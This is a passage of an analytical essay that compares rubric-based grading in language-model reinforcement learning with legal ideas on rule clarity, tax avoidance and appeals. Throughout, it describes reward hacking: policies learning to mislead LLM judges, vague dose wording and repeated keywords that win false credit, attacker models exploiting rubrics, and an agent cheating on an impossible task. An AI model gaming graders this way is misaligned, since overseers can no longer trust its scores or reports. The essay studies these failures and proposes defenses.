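An explanation may also leave out what decided the verdict. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) defines a faithful explanation as one that reflects exactly the features of the texts that determined the decision. A rationalized one persuades readers but cites features that played no causal part. Nobody can directly compare an explanation with the decision process inside a large model, so the paper proposes an indirect test. Keep the answers fixed and change only a cue that ought not to matter, such as a label naming the author. If $X$ is the text under judgment, $c$ and $c'$ are two versions of the cue, $v$ is the verdict and $\phi(e)$ is some measurable property of the explanation $e$, a sound judge should satisfy

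$$v(X,c)=v(X,c')\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,c]=\mathbb{E}[\phi(e)\mid X,c']$$

*The Silent Judge* (2025) reports an experiment of this type. The researchers labelled answers as dating from 2025 or from 1950, and as the work of a human, a language model or an unknown author. The judges favoured answers with the recent date. They also preferred answers labelled as human, followed by those labelled as a model's and then those of unknown origin. Their written justifications did not acknowledge the labels. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measurements, the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped and the share of explanations that mention the label. When the first figure is high and the second is low, the labels are affecting verdicts in a way that readers could not learn from the explanations.

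These experiments compare pairs of answers under artificial labels, which differs considerably from a rubric grader's normal work. Answers in training don't normally come with a label, but the policy can add a cue of its own. In experiments by Wang and colleagues, some policies learned to end with praise for their own answers. The researchers had planted a bonus for this praise, but an ordinary grader with the same weakness might credit the dose criterion because of the praise and then write that the dose is clear. The label test can show that a label affected the verdict, but it can't detect when a judge that ignores every label misreports which part of the answer led to its verdict.

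Human judges don't always report their real reasons either. Schauer calls it close to conventional wisdom that opinions present choices as if earlier cases had compelled them. Some legal realists thought that judges usually sense the right outcome first and find the legal support afterwards. The legal system can tolerate this because a published ground has force whatever the judge's motive was, and the next litigant will quote it. A grader's explanation has no such force. Its value lies almost entirely in the information it gives, so unfaithfulness damages it more than it damages a judicial opinion.

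Explanations can still be useful to a human auditor. Liu and colleagues print the gold judge's reasoning about one of the misleading answers. The judge repeats the answer's false account of the task, concludes that the answer contains nothing adversarial, and gives it a 9. The reasoning didn't prevent the mistake, but it shows how the mistake happened. Mahmoud and colleagues also drew on their graders' explanations to sort false credits into types. Since an explanation may be a rationalization, an auditor should test it. If the grader writes that it credited an answer for its dose, the auditor can delete the dose and see whether the verdict changes.

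### No verdict has to follow the last one's reasons

Suppose the grader credits "a suitable amount of paracetamol for the child's size" as a dose by body weight and explains that the answer links the amount to the child's size. By Schauer's reasoning, that reason should also cover "give less to a smaller child". A court that had given it would have to credit the second phrase too, or explain what makes it different. The grader can reject the second phrase with an equally fluent explanation, because the new message doesn't include its earlier one. Even the same answer can get a different score on a second reading. Liu and colleagues' judges chose their words partly at random, so their reasoning could change and lead to another score.

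A developer could use a program to collect the grader's explanations for all 16 answers to a prompt and flag any reason the grader accepted in one answer and rejected in another. Unless the answers differ in a relevant way, one of the two verdicts must be wrong, and the developer would know this without a reference panel.

Requiring the grader to follow its earlier reasons would carry the same risk as an archive of its own verdicts. The reason about the child's size is a bad one, and a grader that followed it would credit every answer that mentions a small child and states only a vague dose. Courts face a milder version of this problem, and Schauer notes that a court unsure of future cases may deliberately give a narrow reason.

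### Telling the policy why

The losing party can learn from a written opinion what to do differently. In the ordinary training loop, the policy gets no such guidance, because the weight update uses only the reward.

Even that reward may differ from the score the judge's explanation led to. Liu and colleagues used the average of all possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of the score the judge wrote down. A judge that put 70% on a score of 8 and 30% on 6 would produce a reward of 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 6 = 7.4. Their algorithm then applied one advantage, the answer's standing relative to its group, to every token in the answer. If an answer does well because it gives the right dose, training strengthens the sentence wishing the child a quick recovery by the same factor as the sentence with the dose.

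Written critiques could restore some of the missing guidance. The survey *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) lists explaining a score and suggesting improvements among their advantages. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) describes a method in which a critic model writes a critique of a first answer and the answering model then revises that answer. The answering model can tell which sentence to change from a critique such as "The answer gives no amount in milligrams", but not from a reward of 0.7.

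The critic needs training too, and the researchers compare three ways of rewarding it:

- One reward rates the critique alone on six qualities, including whether it is specific, actionable and faithful.
- Another ignores the critique and gives 1 if the revised answer is better than the first, 0.5 if they are about equal, and 0 if it is worse.
- The last considers the whole exchange and asks whether the critique found a real weakness, whether the revision used the advice, and whether that part of the answer improved.

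The first could reward a critique that sounds sensible but leads to no improvement. The second could reward a useless critique if the model improved its answer anyway. The last is closest to what a litigant needs from an opinion, because it checks that the party could act on the reason and did.

A critique in the prompt affects only the current revision unless developers then train the model on the revised answer, as they did in the first phase of Constitutional AI. The policy then learns from an answer that was corrected for a stated reason, which gives it more information than a score would. But a language model still judges whether the revision is better, and Liu and colleagues' policies learned to mislead that kind of judge.

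## Clear, public and consistent rules when the judged party is trained against them

A losing party learns from a written opinion what to change only after it has lost. Lawyers would rather tell everyone the rule beforehand, in words clear enough for different judges to apply the same way. In rubric training, by contrast, the policy usually isn't shown the rubric, and graders often interpret the same rule differently. Better drafting would make graders more consistent, but it could also do harm, because training pushes the policy towards whatever earns reward, and a rule that is always applied the same way is easier to exploit.

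### What the law asks of a rule

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the American legal theorist Lon Fuller imagined a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight ways. At one point Rex keeps his code secret, and later he publishes one that nobody can understand. Fuller concluded that law must be general, public, clear, consistent, fairly stable, possible to obey and limited to future conduct, and that officials must apply it as announced. He thought a system that failed completely on any of these points wouldn't be a legal system.

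American courts enforce part of this list through the void-for-vagueness doctrine. A criminal law must give ordinary people fair notice of what it forbids, and it must limit arbitrary enforcement. In *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), the Supreme Court struck down an ordinance that made it a crime for three or more people to gather on a sidewalk and behave in a way "annoying" to passers-by. Some principles for AI are no clearer, such as one He et al. cite that tells the grader to choose the "most worthwhile" response.

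If a statute is valid but unclear, judges can use canons of interpretation, which are rules of thumb for reading legal texts. Under one canon, they treat a list as complete and exclude anything the drafters left out. Under another, they assume that every word has some effect.

Legislators can also choose when to settle what a law means. In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), Kaplow defines a rule as a command whose content is settled before people act, and a standard as one whose content is settled afterwards, when someone judges what they did. A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Either kind of command can be crude or elaborate, as Kaplow stresses again in *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012). A rule takes more work to write, but people and courts have to work out the content of a standard each time, so a rule is worth the extra work when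 the same situation recurs often.

By this definition, "gives a paracetamol dose by body weight" is a rule and "gives sound advice" is a standard. The rule leaves the grader much less to work out. The difference has less effect on a policy that isn't given the rubric, since even the most precise rule can't tell it in advance what will be rewarded.

### How often graders disagree

To measure how much room for interpretation AI principles leave, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from the constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models. They had five open models (two Qwen models, two Gemma models and Llama 3.3) judge whether answers complied with the rules. The answers came from WildChat, a collection of a million real conversations with ChatGPT. The models checked 1,000 conversations against all 56 rules, and 5,000 against the five rules with the most disagreement.

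The measure of disagreement is entropy. If a share $p$ of the judges say an answer complies, the entropy is

$$D = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

It is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one judge dissented in more than half the conversations. The judges disagreed most on a rule that the response must clearly recognize a right to equality and protection against discrimination, and were unanimous in only 6% of cases. The average entropy for that rule was 0.81, which implies that they split three to two in about half the conversations. They disagreed 86% of the time about whether a response showed a desire "solely for humanity's benefit", and 24% of the time on a rule against torture and slavery.

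Some of this disagreement probably comes from how the researchers adapted the rules. Anthropic's principles told a model which of two responses to prefer, for example the one that most encourages freedom and equality. The adapted rules require every response to do so. An answer about a spreadsheet formula neither recognizes nor denies a right to equality, so a judge has to guess whether it complies. As He and colleagues point out, Constitutional AI has no step for deciding whether a principle applies to a case, although a grader choosing between two answers can at least compare them.

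All five model judges also tended, without being told to, to prefer a broad, purposive reading of a rule over a narrow, literal one when the two led to opposite verdicts. On a few rules, though, most of them preferred the narrow reading. If graders read rubrics the same way, this could be one source of false credits, because a broad reading of "gives a dose" lets more answers pass.

### Telling graders how to read

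The researchers then added an interpretive strategy to the judges' instructions. They wrote twelve strategies based on *Reading Law*, a treatise by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. The table gives the average entropy for the five rules with the most disagreement.

| The response must... | No strategy | Best strategy | Worst strategy |
|---|---|---|---|
| recognize a right to equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (treat lists as complete) | 0.79 |
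| desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (give every word effect) | 0.71 |
| be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (treat lists as complete) | 0.67 |
| assume little about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (follow the purpose) | 0.55 |
| show caution | 0.56 | 0.42 (reconcile the parts) | 0.57 |

In 55 of the 60 combinations of rule and strategy, the judges disagreed less than they had without a strategy. No strategy worked best for every rule. Following the purpose helped most on assumptions about the user and didn't help at all on human control. The researchers picked these rules because the judges disagreed so much under the plain instructions, so any other instructions might have reduced the disagreement somewhat.

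Allowing fewer strategies can increase disagreement even when judges follow them correctly, although He and colleagues argue that it must reduce disagreement, or at least not increase it. A canon helps only if it rules out the readings that cause the disagreement. For example, if four of five permitted readings say yes and one says no, the entropy is 0.72 bits. If only one reading of each kind is permitted, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

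Strategies can also make judges disagree on cases where they had been unanimous. For the rule about humanity's benefit, every strategy lowered the average entropy. With all except one, however, entropy typically rose more in the previously unanimous cases than it fell in the others. The average still fell because so few cases had been unanimous.

### Rewriting the rule

Legislatures and agencies can also redraft an unclear rule, and the researchers automated this too. A small model proposed new wordings, and a larger one, Qwen2.5-32B, judged answers under each wording twelve times, once per strategy. In one method, the researchers asked the small model for revisions and kept the one that produced the least disagreement. In another, they trained the small model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for agreement and, to a lesser extent, for staying close to the original text. The best revisions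 nearly eliminated disagreement on 5,000 new conversations.

| Subject | Original duty | Revised duty | Average entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Torture, slavery and cruelty | discourage and oppose | not promote or condone | 0.265 → 0.027 |
| Privacy, property and association | respect | not infringe | 0.345 → 0.096 |
| Freedom of thought and religion | respect | not violate | 0.317 → 0.051 |
| Threats to humanity | minimize | prioritize reducing | 0.413 → 0.033 |
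| Long-term risks to humanity | minimize | prioritize reducing | 0.337 → 0.016 |

Three of the revisions replace a requirement with a prohibition. The spreadsheet answer doesn't obviously "oppose" torture, but it clearly doesn't promote it. So the judges may agree more because ordinary answers almost always comply with the revised rule. The drafters may have wanted that, but a criterion that every answer meets gives group-relative training no difference in scores to learn from.

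Seven people checked whether the revisions had changed a rule's meaning. For the small model trained on all five rules together, most of them found no substantial change in any rule. The untrained method did much worse, turning the rule about long-term risks to humanity into a demand that every response include a song or rhyme promoting safe behaviour. This is a small case of reward hacking, because the method selected for agreement and readers of any school can agree on whether a response contains a song.

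### Why agreement doesn't prevent exploitation

WildChat answers come from ordinary conversations, and no policy had learned to exploit these five judges before writing them, so the experiment is of limited use to anyone building a grader for training. Suppose a criterion requires an answer to give a dose by body weight, and five graders judge two vague answers that should both fail.

| Answer | Five graders | Entropy | Average credit |
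|---|---|---|---|
| "A suitable amount for the child's size" | yes, yes, yes, yes, yes | 0 | 1.0 |
| "A little paracetamol" | yes, yes, no, no, no | 0.97 | 0.4 |

Searching for disagreement between the graders would flag only the second answer. But the first is the better exploit, because it earns full credit from every grader. Consistency matters for fairness, because similar answers get similar verdicts, but it doesn't show that the verdicts are right. Graders are likely to share errors in practice, since even the weak and strong graders that Mahmoud and colleagues tested made similar kinds of mistakes.

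A criterion can also be clear enough for graders to apply without error and still be a poor measure of quality. *Rubric Dropout* prints a rubric for scoring answers about nursemaid's elbow, a common injury in toddlers. One criterion requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity", and another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. A court would not find either criterion vague, but a policy can meet both by repeating the words, even if the explanation around them makes no sense.

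### Law's own answer to avoidance

Tax law has the same problem with taxpayers who study its wording. In *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935), Evelyn Gregory's company held shares that she wanted to sell. If she had taken them out directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. So she set up a new company, had the shares moved into it, and dissolved it six days after creating it. She described this as a corporate reorganization, which the statute exempted. The US Supreme Court accepted that she had followed the statute's terms step by step, but ruled against her because creating a company that never did any business wasn't a reorganization in the sense Congress meant.

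This approach of looking past a transaction's form to its substance has since become part of written law. Since 2010, the US tax code has required that, apart from their effect on federal income tax, certain transactions meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position and have a substantial purpose. Britain's general anti-abuse rule of 2013 covers arrangements that nobody could reasonably regard as a reasonable course of action. Both are standards in Kaplow's sense, added to thousands of detailed rules. Taxpayers complain that such provisions are vague, but legislators accept this because a precise ban would only help avoiders find the next loophole.

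A rubric could include a similar provision that sets the reward to zero if an answer matches the criteria's wording without giving the reader what the criteria were meant to secure. A grader could apply the question about substance by asking whether a phrase would still be useful to a reader if nobody were scoring the answer. The question about purpose wouldn't transfer well, because a policy leaves no evidence of intent such as letters to an accountant, and training can spread a phrase without any plan behind it.

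Such a provision wouldn't need to work very often. Say a sound answer earns 0.6 and an exploit adds 0.1. The grader catches a share $c$ of exploiting answers and wrongly condemns a share $f$ of sound ones. Exploiting then pays only if

$$0.7\,(1-c) > 0.6\,(1-f)$$

When $f$ is 5%, exploiting scores no better on average than answering soundly once the grader catches about 19% of exploits, assuming its misses are random. If the grader always misses one style of exploit, training can move the policy to that style, which scores 0.7 while sound answers average 0.57. The provision then widens the advantage of exploiting from 0.1 to 0.13.

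Existing evidence gives some reason to expect that judges applying a broad standard will miss flaws in predictable ways. When Liu and colleagues warned their large judge about a misleading pattern in a policy's answers, the warning didn't help. But judges without a rubric noticed the bloated medical answers that Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics rewarded. A broad standard may therefore be more useful for checking answers outside the training loop, where the policy doesn't adapt to the standard's blind spots.

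Tax authorities also apply their general provisions rarely and with a lot of help. Britain's tax authority, for example, must consult an independent panel before it can invoke the anti-abuse rule, and the taxpayer can respond. A grader would have to apply the standard to a million answers per training run, using only the text of each answer.

### Testing a rubric before anyone trains on it

Developers can also look for loopholes before training starts. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents 169 tasks that push a model towards a conclusion its evidence doesn't support. Each task has a small, closed set of documents and a certificate that lists what an honest answer may and may not claim. A model that hasn't seen the certificate writes a rubric. Claude Opus 5 then reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku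 4.5, scores that answer and an honest one. The rubric counts as exploited if Opus's answer violates the certificate but scores at least as high as the honest one.

In one task, the user demands a single figure for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials of prevention and give no such figure. One generated rubric awarded full credit for "0.0%" because there were no trials, which treats a lack of evidence as evidence of no effect. The criterion's clarity made it easier to exploit, and the attacker's answer of 0.0% scored 100 while the honest answer scored 36.

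Eleven models wrote rubrics for 150 of the tasks, and the share that the attacker exploited ranged from 8% for Claude Opus 5's rubrics to 26% for GPT-5.4-mini's. On 45 tasks chosen for their difficulty, the range was 36% to 98%. The attacker never exploited the rubrics for those 45 tasks that were written to follow the certificates, so sound rubrics are possible for these tasks, but their author had to know the right answer already.

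Qin and colleagues also tried something like a broad standard at the drafting stage, telling three of the models to make sure that the rubric rewarded faithful handling of the evidence. On the difficult tasks, exploitation fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. With 45 tasks and one rubric per task, chance could account for much of these declines, and many rubrics remained exploitable.

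These rates depend heavily on which model decides whether an answer violates the certificate. For the same 45 rubrics and the same answers, Claude Opus 5 put exploitation at 33%, Gemini 3.8 Flash at 67% and GPT-5.6 Sol at 76%. A written certificate evidently left the three models a good deal to interpret. (The attacker also reads the rubric, which a policy in ordinary rubric training can't do, but it gets one attempt where a policy gets many.)

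*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses attacks of this kind to repair rubrics, much as a legislature might hire tax advisers to look for loopholes in each bill before passing it. One model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect, such as placing Paris in Asia when the rubric only checks that it is the capital of France. After a separate judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the flawed answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds the other criteria intact. The process repeats for up to seven rounds.

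The team tested the rubrics on pairs of answers in which one was known to be better. Rubrics from the full method ranked the better answer higher in 77.1% of cases, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote in a single pass and 74.0% for the best competing method. When the attacker only described possible defects, the figure was 71.7%, so most of the gain depended on producing an actual answer that passed the rubric despite its defects. The number of criteria hardly changed, which suggests that the repairs sharpened existing criteria more than they added new ones.

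The repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures in training runs on 2,000 prompts with three small policies. Some of the leads were small, and the judge throughout was GPT-4.1, which Liu and colleagues' policies had learned to mislead. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, the judge that confirms defects can also be wrong, and its mistakes then become part of the rubric. An attacker with seven attempts will also miss loopholes that appear among a million answers.

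### Scoring a random part of the rubric

*Rubric Dropout* makes the reward less predictable without changing the rubric. At each training step, a program removes a random share of the criteria, often 30% or 50%, and calculates the reward from the rest. The same criteria apply to all 16 answers to a prompt, so the comparison between them stays fair. The team trained Qwen3 models of three sizes with GPT-4o-mini as the grader. Every 20 steps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model that costs 20 times as much, score each model's answers to new prompts.

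Without dropout, the stronger model's score for the largest medical policy rose to 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training grader's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows the stronger model's average scores between steps 400 and 600.

| Policy size | Medical: none / 30% / 50% dropped | Science: none / 30% / 50% dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 28.2 / 29.2 / 30.1 | 50.4 / 56.8 / 57.4 |
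| 4 billion | 23.2 / 23.9 / 26.2 | 41.6 / 47.0 / 43.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 16.3 / 18.0 / 16.3 | 34.4 / 36.8 / 37.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't stop it. The largest science policy fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout, and 16.4 points when dropout removed half the criteria. At step 600 of the run without dropout, GPT-4o-mini credited 43% of all the criteria even though the stronger model rejected them. In that dropout run, the share was 35%. Almost none of GPT-4o-mini's errors were rejections of criteria that the stronger model credited.

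The medical gains may be partly chance. The team repeated the 50% setting only once, for the medical policy with 4 billion parameters. The two runs averaged 26.2 and 23.1, compared with 23.2 for the policy without dropout. The science gains of five to seven points are harder to explain as chance, though they also come from single runs.

The arithmetic suggests why the effect is limited. For criterion $k$, let $w_k$ be the weight and $d_k$ the answer's verdict minus the average verdict in its group. The answer's lead over the group is $u=\sum_k w_k d_k$. If the program removes each criterion with probability $f$, the lead that remains has

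$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2 d_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each lead their groups by 6 points, one because of a single criterion and the other because of six criteria worth a point each. If half the criteria are removed at random at each step, both leads average 3, but the first switches between 6 and 0 while the second usually stays between 2 and 4. The researchers suggest that the larger swings slow the learning of tricks that depend on one criterion, though they offer this as motivation rather than an established mechanism.

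The same formula shows that dropout shrinks false and deserved credits by the same factor on average, so an exploit that raised the reward before dropout still raises it. Dividing by the group's spread afterwards complicates this a little. If a habit wins false credit under many criteria at once, as vague wording throughout might, dropout adds little noise to its score, as with the broad lead.

Near-duplicate criteria weaken dropout further. If three criteria test for the same thing in different words, removing half the criteria at random removes all three only one time in eight. The researchers therefore grouped similar criteria and removed them together, which raised scores further in their main comparisons. In the setting with repeated runs, grouping scored higher in one comparison and lower in the other.

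### Which rule the policy should learn

Fuller would have condemned a court that decided by lot which parts of the law to apply. People plan their lives around the law, and a state that punishes them under rules they couldn't have known treats them as objects to manage. A policy trained against a rubric doesn't plan around it, and a low reward isn't a punishment for breaking a promise to obey it. The main objection to unpredictable rules is therefore much weaker in training.

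Even citizens have no right to predict everything. A tax authority may choose whom to audit at random and keep its selection methods secret without making the tax code less clear. Dropout is more like a random audit than a vague law, because the criteria stay the same and only the selection changes. A grader that interprets "gives a dose" differently from one answer to the next is much harder to justify, because it makes the content of the rule unpredictable.

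Meir Dan-Cohen's article *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to judge what people did. Dan-Cohen imagined the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, each group hearing only its own rules. The public would hear that theft is a crime. The officials would also hear that they should excuse a thief who acted under a threat few people could have resisted. If the public knew about the excuse, some people might give in to threats too easily. In reality the separation is incomplete, because people learn what courts do.

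Rubric training reverses the separation Dan-Cohen had in mind. It seems to achieve that separation, since the grader reads the rubric and the policy doesn't. But the policy still learns the decision rule, including its mistakes, through the reward, without ever seeing the conduct rule.

Developers can correct this by giving the policy the conduct rule directly, as deliberative alignment does, and varying how they check compliance. For example, they might tell the policy to state doses in milligrams per kilogram, then sometimes have a stronger model check the figure and sometimes test whether a parent could follow the advice. Varying the checks would make it harder for the policy to learn which violations go undetected.

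A policy can follow a rule only if it can learn it. With dropout at moderate rates it still can, because the average reward reflects the whole rubric. But with 60% of the criteria removed, the largest medical policy scored 27.7, slightly below the policy trained without dropout. The researchers think too few criteria were left at each step to cover what makes an answer good.

The reply is stronger when the checks reward something other than the announced rule, because training reinforces what the checks reward. Rex's last failure was similar, in that his judgments stopped matching his published code.

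## Which errors a right of appeal can correct

Clear rules don't prevent every mistake, so a party who thinks the judge misapplied a rule can ask a higher court to look again. A developer could copy this by having a stronger model review contested grades. But a grade gets reviewed only if someone contests it, and in training nobody has a reason to contest credit given by mistake.

### Why a losing party makes a good inspector

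Shavell (1995), in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction*, asked why a legal system would pay for a second court when it could spend the money on improving the first. He answers that losing parties often know whether the judge made a mistake. If mostly the wronged parties appeal, the higher court can correct many errors while hearing few cases. He thinks litigants should start appeals because they already have this knowledge, whereas a higher court would have to study a case to find out whether it was worth hearing.

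People who deserved to lose would also like a second chance, so something has to discourage them. Shavell gives the condition in a footnote to his *Reply to a Comment on “The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction”* (1996). If $R_c$ is what a party can expect to gain by appealing a wrong decision, $R_n$ the expected gain from appealing a right one, and $c$ the cost of an appeal, then only wronged parties appeal when

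$$R_c > c > R_n$$

Suppose $50,000 is at stake, and the higher court reverses 80% of the wrong decisions it hears and 10% of the right ones. Then the expected gain from appealing is $40,000 for a loser who should have won ($R_c$) and $5,000 for one who should have lost ($R_n$). If the legal bill for an appeal is $15,000, only losers who should have won will appeal. If the bill is only $2,000, every loser appeals, but the court can deter those who should have lost by adding a fee of $10,000. If the bill is $60,000, nobody appeals, but a subsidy of $45,000 brings it down to $15,000.

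A single cost works less well when the stakes vary. A company with $500,000 at stake would pay the $15,000 even for a weak appeal, because a 10% chance of success is worth $50,000. Someone with $10,000 at stake wouldn't pay it even for a good one. With these reversal rates, one cost can deter every weak appeal without deterring any good ones only if the largest stake is less than eight times the smallest.

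In practice, litigants don't separate strong appeals from weak ones very well. Shavell (2010), in *On the Design of the Appeals Process*, says that hundreds of thousands of appeals are brought in America each year and about three-quarters fail. He suggests that appellants bring too many partly because they don't pay the other side's costs or the court's.

Edward Schwartz objected that if only wronged parties appeal, the higher court could infer from the appeal itself that the judge had erred. Shavell replied that courts don't reason this way, and that the teachers of civil procedure he consulted thought it would be unseemly for them to do so. *Does the Appeals Process Lower the Occurrence of Legal Errors?* (Chopard, Marion and Roussey, 2014) quotes Shavell's earlier point that if courts reversed every decision, people with no grievance would start appealing too.

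A model acting as the higher court might well treat the fact that an appeal was brought as evidence that it should succeed, which judges avoid doing. If developers trained it on past appeals, and nine in ten deserved to succeed, it could score 90% by granting them all. The model being graded would then learn to appeal everything.

### What a policy would and wouldn't appeal

In the fever rubric, giving a dose by body weight is worth 3 of the 10 points. Suppose the grader overlooks a proper dose in an answer, making the reward 0.3 too low. If the higher verifier (the stronger model that reviews contested verdicts) restores such credits 90% of the time, an appeal adds 0.27 to the reward on average. If another answer gives no dose and the verifier would mistakenly credit it 10% of the time, an appeal adds only 0.03 on average. Deducting 0.1 from the reward for each appeal would therefore leave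 the first appeal worth making but not the second. A developer can set this deduction freely, but a court cannot do the same with lawyers' fees.

The policy has no reason to appeal the answer whose "suitable amount" the grader wrongly accepted as a dose, whatever the charge for appealing. A successful appeal would lower the answer's reward by 0.3, so the expected gain from appealing is −0.27. The developer would have to give the policy a bonus of more than 0.27 to report the mistake. But then a vague dose would earn 0.3 from the false credit, lose 0.27 on average when reported, and earn a bonus larger than that loss. Training would therefore favour writing vague doses and reporting them over writing proper ones.

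A right of appeal therefore leaves all the false credits in place. The table shows how appeals would change the error rates that Mahmoud and colleagues measured on the untrained policy's answers, assuming the policy appeals every false denial and always wins.

| Grader and subject | False credits (share of verdicts) | False denials (share of verdicts) | Share of errors left after appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
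| Weak, medical | 10.3% | 6.8% | 60% |
| Weak, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | 82% |
| Strong, medical | 4.8% | 3.2% | 60% |
| Strong, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 70% |

The errors left over are also the more harmful ones, as Egashira and colleagues' experiments showed.

Even so, correcting false denials can reduce reward hacking indirectly. The weak medical grader missed roughly 23% of the criteria that answers met, so an answer stating a proper dose would get credit for it about 77% of the time. If the same grader accepted a vague phrase 90% of the time, training would favour the vague phrase. If appeals corrected every false denial, the proper dose would always get credit and training would favour it instead, even though nobody had contested the vague phrase. If the grader always accepted the vague phrase, appeals could only make the two score equally.

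The policy also can't contest a verdict without access to it, and ordinary rubric training shows the policy neither the verdicts nor the rubric. Showing it both would reveal exactly which phrases the grader accepts. A developer could instead have a separate model file appeals for the policy, much as a lawyer does for a client, and keep the rubric out of the policy's prompts.

Shavell's argument also depends on the losing party knowing something the higher court would have to work to find out. A rubric verdict depends only on the text of an answer, which the higher verifier can read, so the policy as appellant could only save it some effort by pointing to the right sentence. The policy can contribute more in tasks where it uses tools, because it may have tried to open a file and found that the file wasn't there.

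In a civil case, an error in one party's favour harms the other party, who can appeal. In group-relative training, an error in favour of one answer can similarly lower another answer's advantage. In the fever example, the false credit for the vague answer cut the advantage of the answer with the real dose from 1.37 to 0.95. But the same policy generated both answers, and nobody in the training loop has the job of defending the better one.

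### Acquittals the prosecution can't appeal

American criminal law has the same asymmetry on purpose. Defendants can appeal a conviction, but prosecutors can't appeal most acquittals, because the Constitution protects people from being tried twice for the same offence (double jeopardy). The Supreme Court once let an acquittal stand even though it described the acquittal as resting on an "egregiously erroneous foundation" (quoted in Alogna, 2001, *Double Jeopardy, Acquittal Appeals, and the Law-Fact Distinction*). The trial judge had stopped the trial after hearing only some of the prosecution's witnesses.

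The government may appeal a purely legal ruling if correcting it would require no new finding of fact, but prosecutors rarely do. In the 1990s, federal prosecutors appealed the acquittal in *United States v. Lynch*, and a panel of the Second Circuit refused to hear the case. Half of the circuit's judges then voted to rehear it, one vote short of the majority needed.

*Truth, Error, and Criminal Law* calls this asymmetry probably the largest source of avoidable error in the judicial system. Stith (1990) traced its effects beyond the single trial in *The Risk of Legal Error in Criminal Cases*. A trial judge who wants to avoid reversal has a reason to decide close questions for the defence. The law of evidence also gradually shifts in the defendant's favour, because higher courts hear only complaints that a ruling was too harsh. Defence lawyers seldom contest a confession that was clearly voluntary,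 so appeal judges see mostly doubtful ones and may start to treat the less voluntary among them as involuntary.

The drift that Stith described could easily occur in grading. Suppose a developer builds the grader's archive of decided cases from rulings on appeal. Every ruling would be about whether a denial was too strict. Some would push the grader to be more lenient, the rest would support its current standard, and none would correct it for giving too much credit.

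Economists who study one-sided appeals argue that they don't necessarily leave more errors, because judges may change how hard they work. Shavell (2006), in *The Appeals Process and Adjudicator Incentives*, argues that the threat of appeal improves decisions. Chopard and colleagues reply that a judge who cares mainly about just outcomes may take less care if a higher court will catch the mistakes. When only convictions can be appealed, that judge can't rely on the higher court to convict the guilty, while a judge who worries about being reversed can acquit without risk. Khanna (2001), in *How Does Double Jeopardy Help Defendants?*, questions whether the rule always benefits defendants. A grader whose weights stay fixed doesn't respond to any of these incentives, so the arithmetic in the table is a better guide to grading than to courts.

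American law accepts the extra errors for reasons that don't apply to training. The Supreme Court has said that the state shouldn't use its resources to make "repeated attempts to convict" someone, putting them through expense and anxiety. The rule also reflects William Blackstone's precept that ten guilty people should go free before one innocent person suffers. In training, contesting a credit puts nobody through a second ordeal. False credits also do more damage than false denials, so a developer should want the reverse of Blackstone's ratio.

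### A proposal to let the policy object

A speculative proposal from August 2026 would give policies a right of appeal. It was a response to the July attack on Hugging Face. According to the proposal, OpenAI's agents had been given a task that was impossible because required files were missing. An agent that can't complete a task and can't report this can earn the reward only by cheating.

Under the proposal, the policy can stop at any point and claim that the task is impossible. It must attach evidence that another model can check, such as a record showing that a file is absent, or ask the one question whose answer would let it continue. It also states the probability that its appeal will succeed. A separate verifier accepts the appeal, rejects it, or passes it to a more powerful verifier if the case is unclear, and a person decides the hardest cases. If the appeal succeeds, the developer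 restarts the task.

The policy can contest its score in the same way. Some mathematics verifiers fail to recognise that two formulas are equivalent, and others require an answer format that the task never mentioned. These false denials are easy to prove, so this part of the proposal suits them well. Appeals would also give developers a list of broken tasks, which they now have to find by studying training curves.

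The obvious danger is a flood of bad appeals. The proposal tries to prevent it by scoring the stated probability with the Brier rule, a standard way of grading forecasts. If $p$ is the stated chance and $o$ is 1 for a successful appeal and 0 for a failed one, the loss is $(p-o)^2$. When the real chance is $q$, the expected loss is

$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The policy can't change the last term, so it minimizes its expected loss by setting $p$ equal to $q$. If the true chance is 0.2, claiming 0.9 has an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.01 + 0.8 × 0.81 = 0.65, while claiming 0.2 has an expected loss of 0.16.

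The Brier loss could serve as the cost in Shavell's inequality. If a developer subtracts it from the reward, an honestly labelled appeal worth $v$ points gains $qv$ and loses $q(1-q)$ on average, so it raises the expected reward only when $q$ is greater than $1-v$. In the fever example, $v$ is 0.3, so an appeal needs more than a 70% chance of success. The appeal about the overlooked dose, at 90%, meets that threshold, but the one about the missing dose, at 10%, doesn't.

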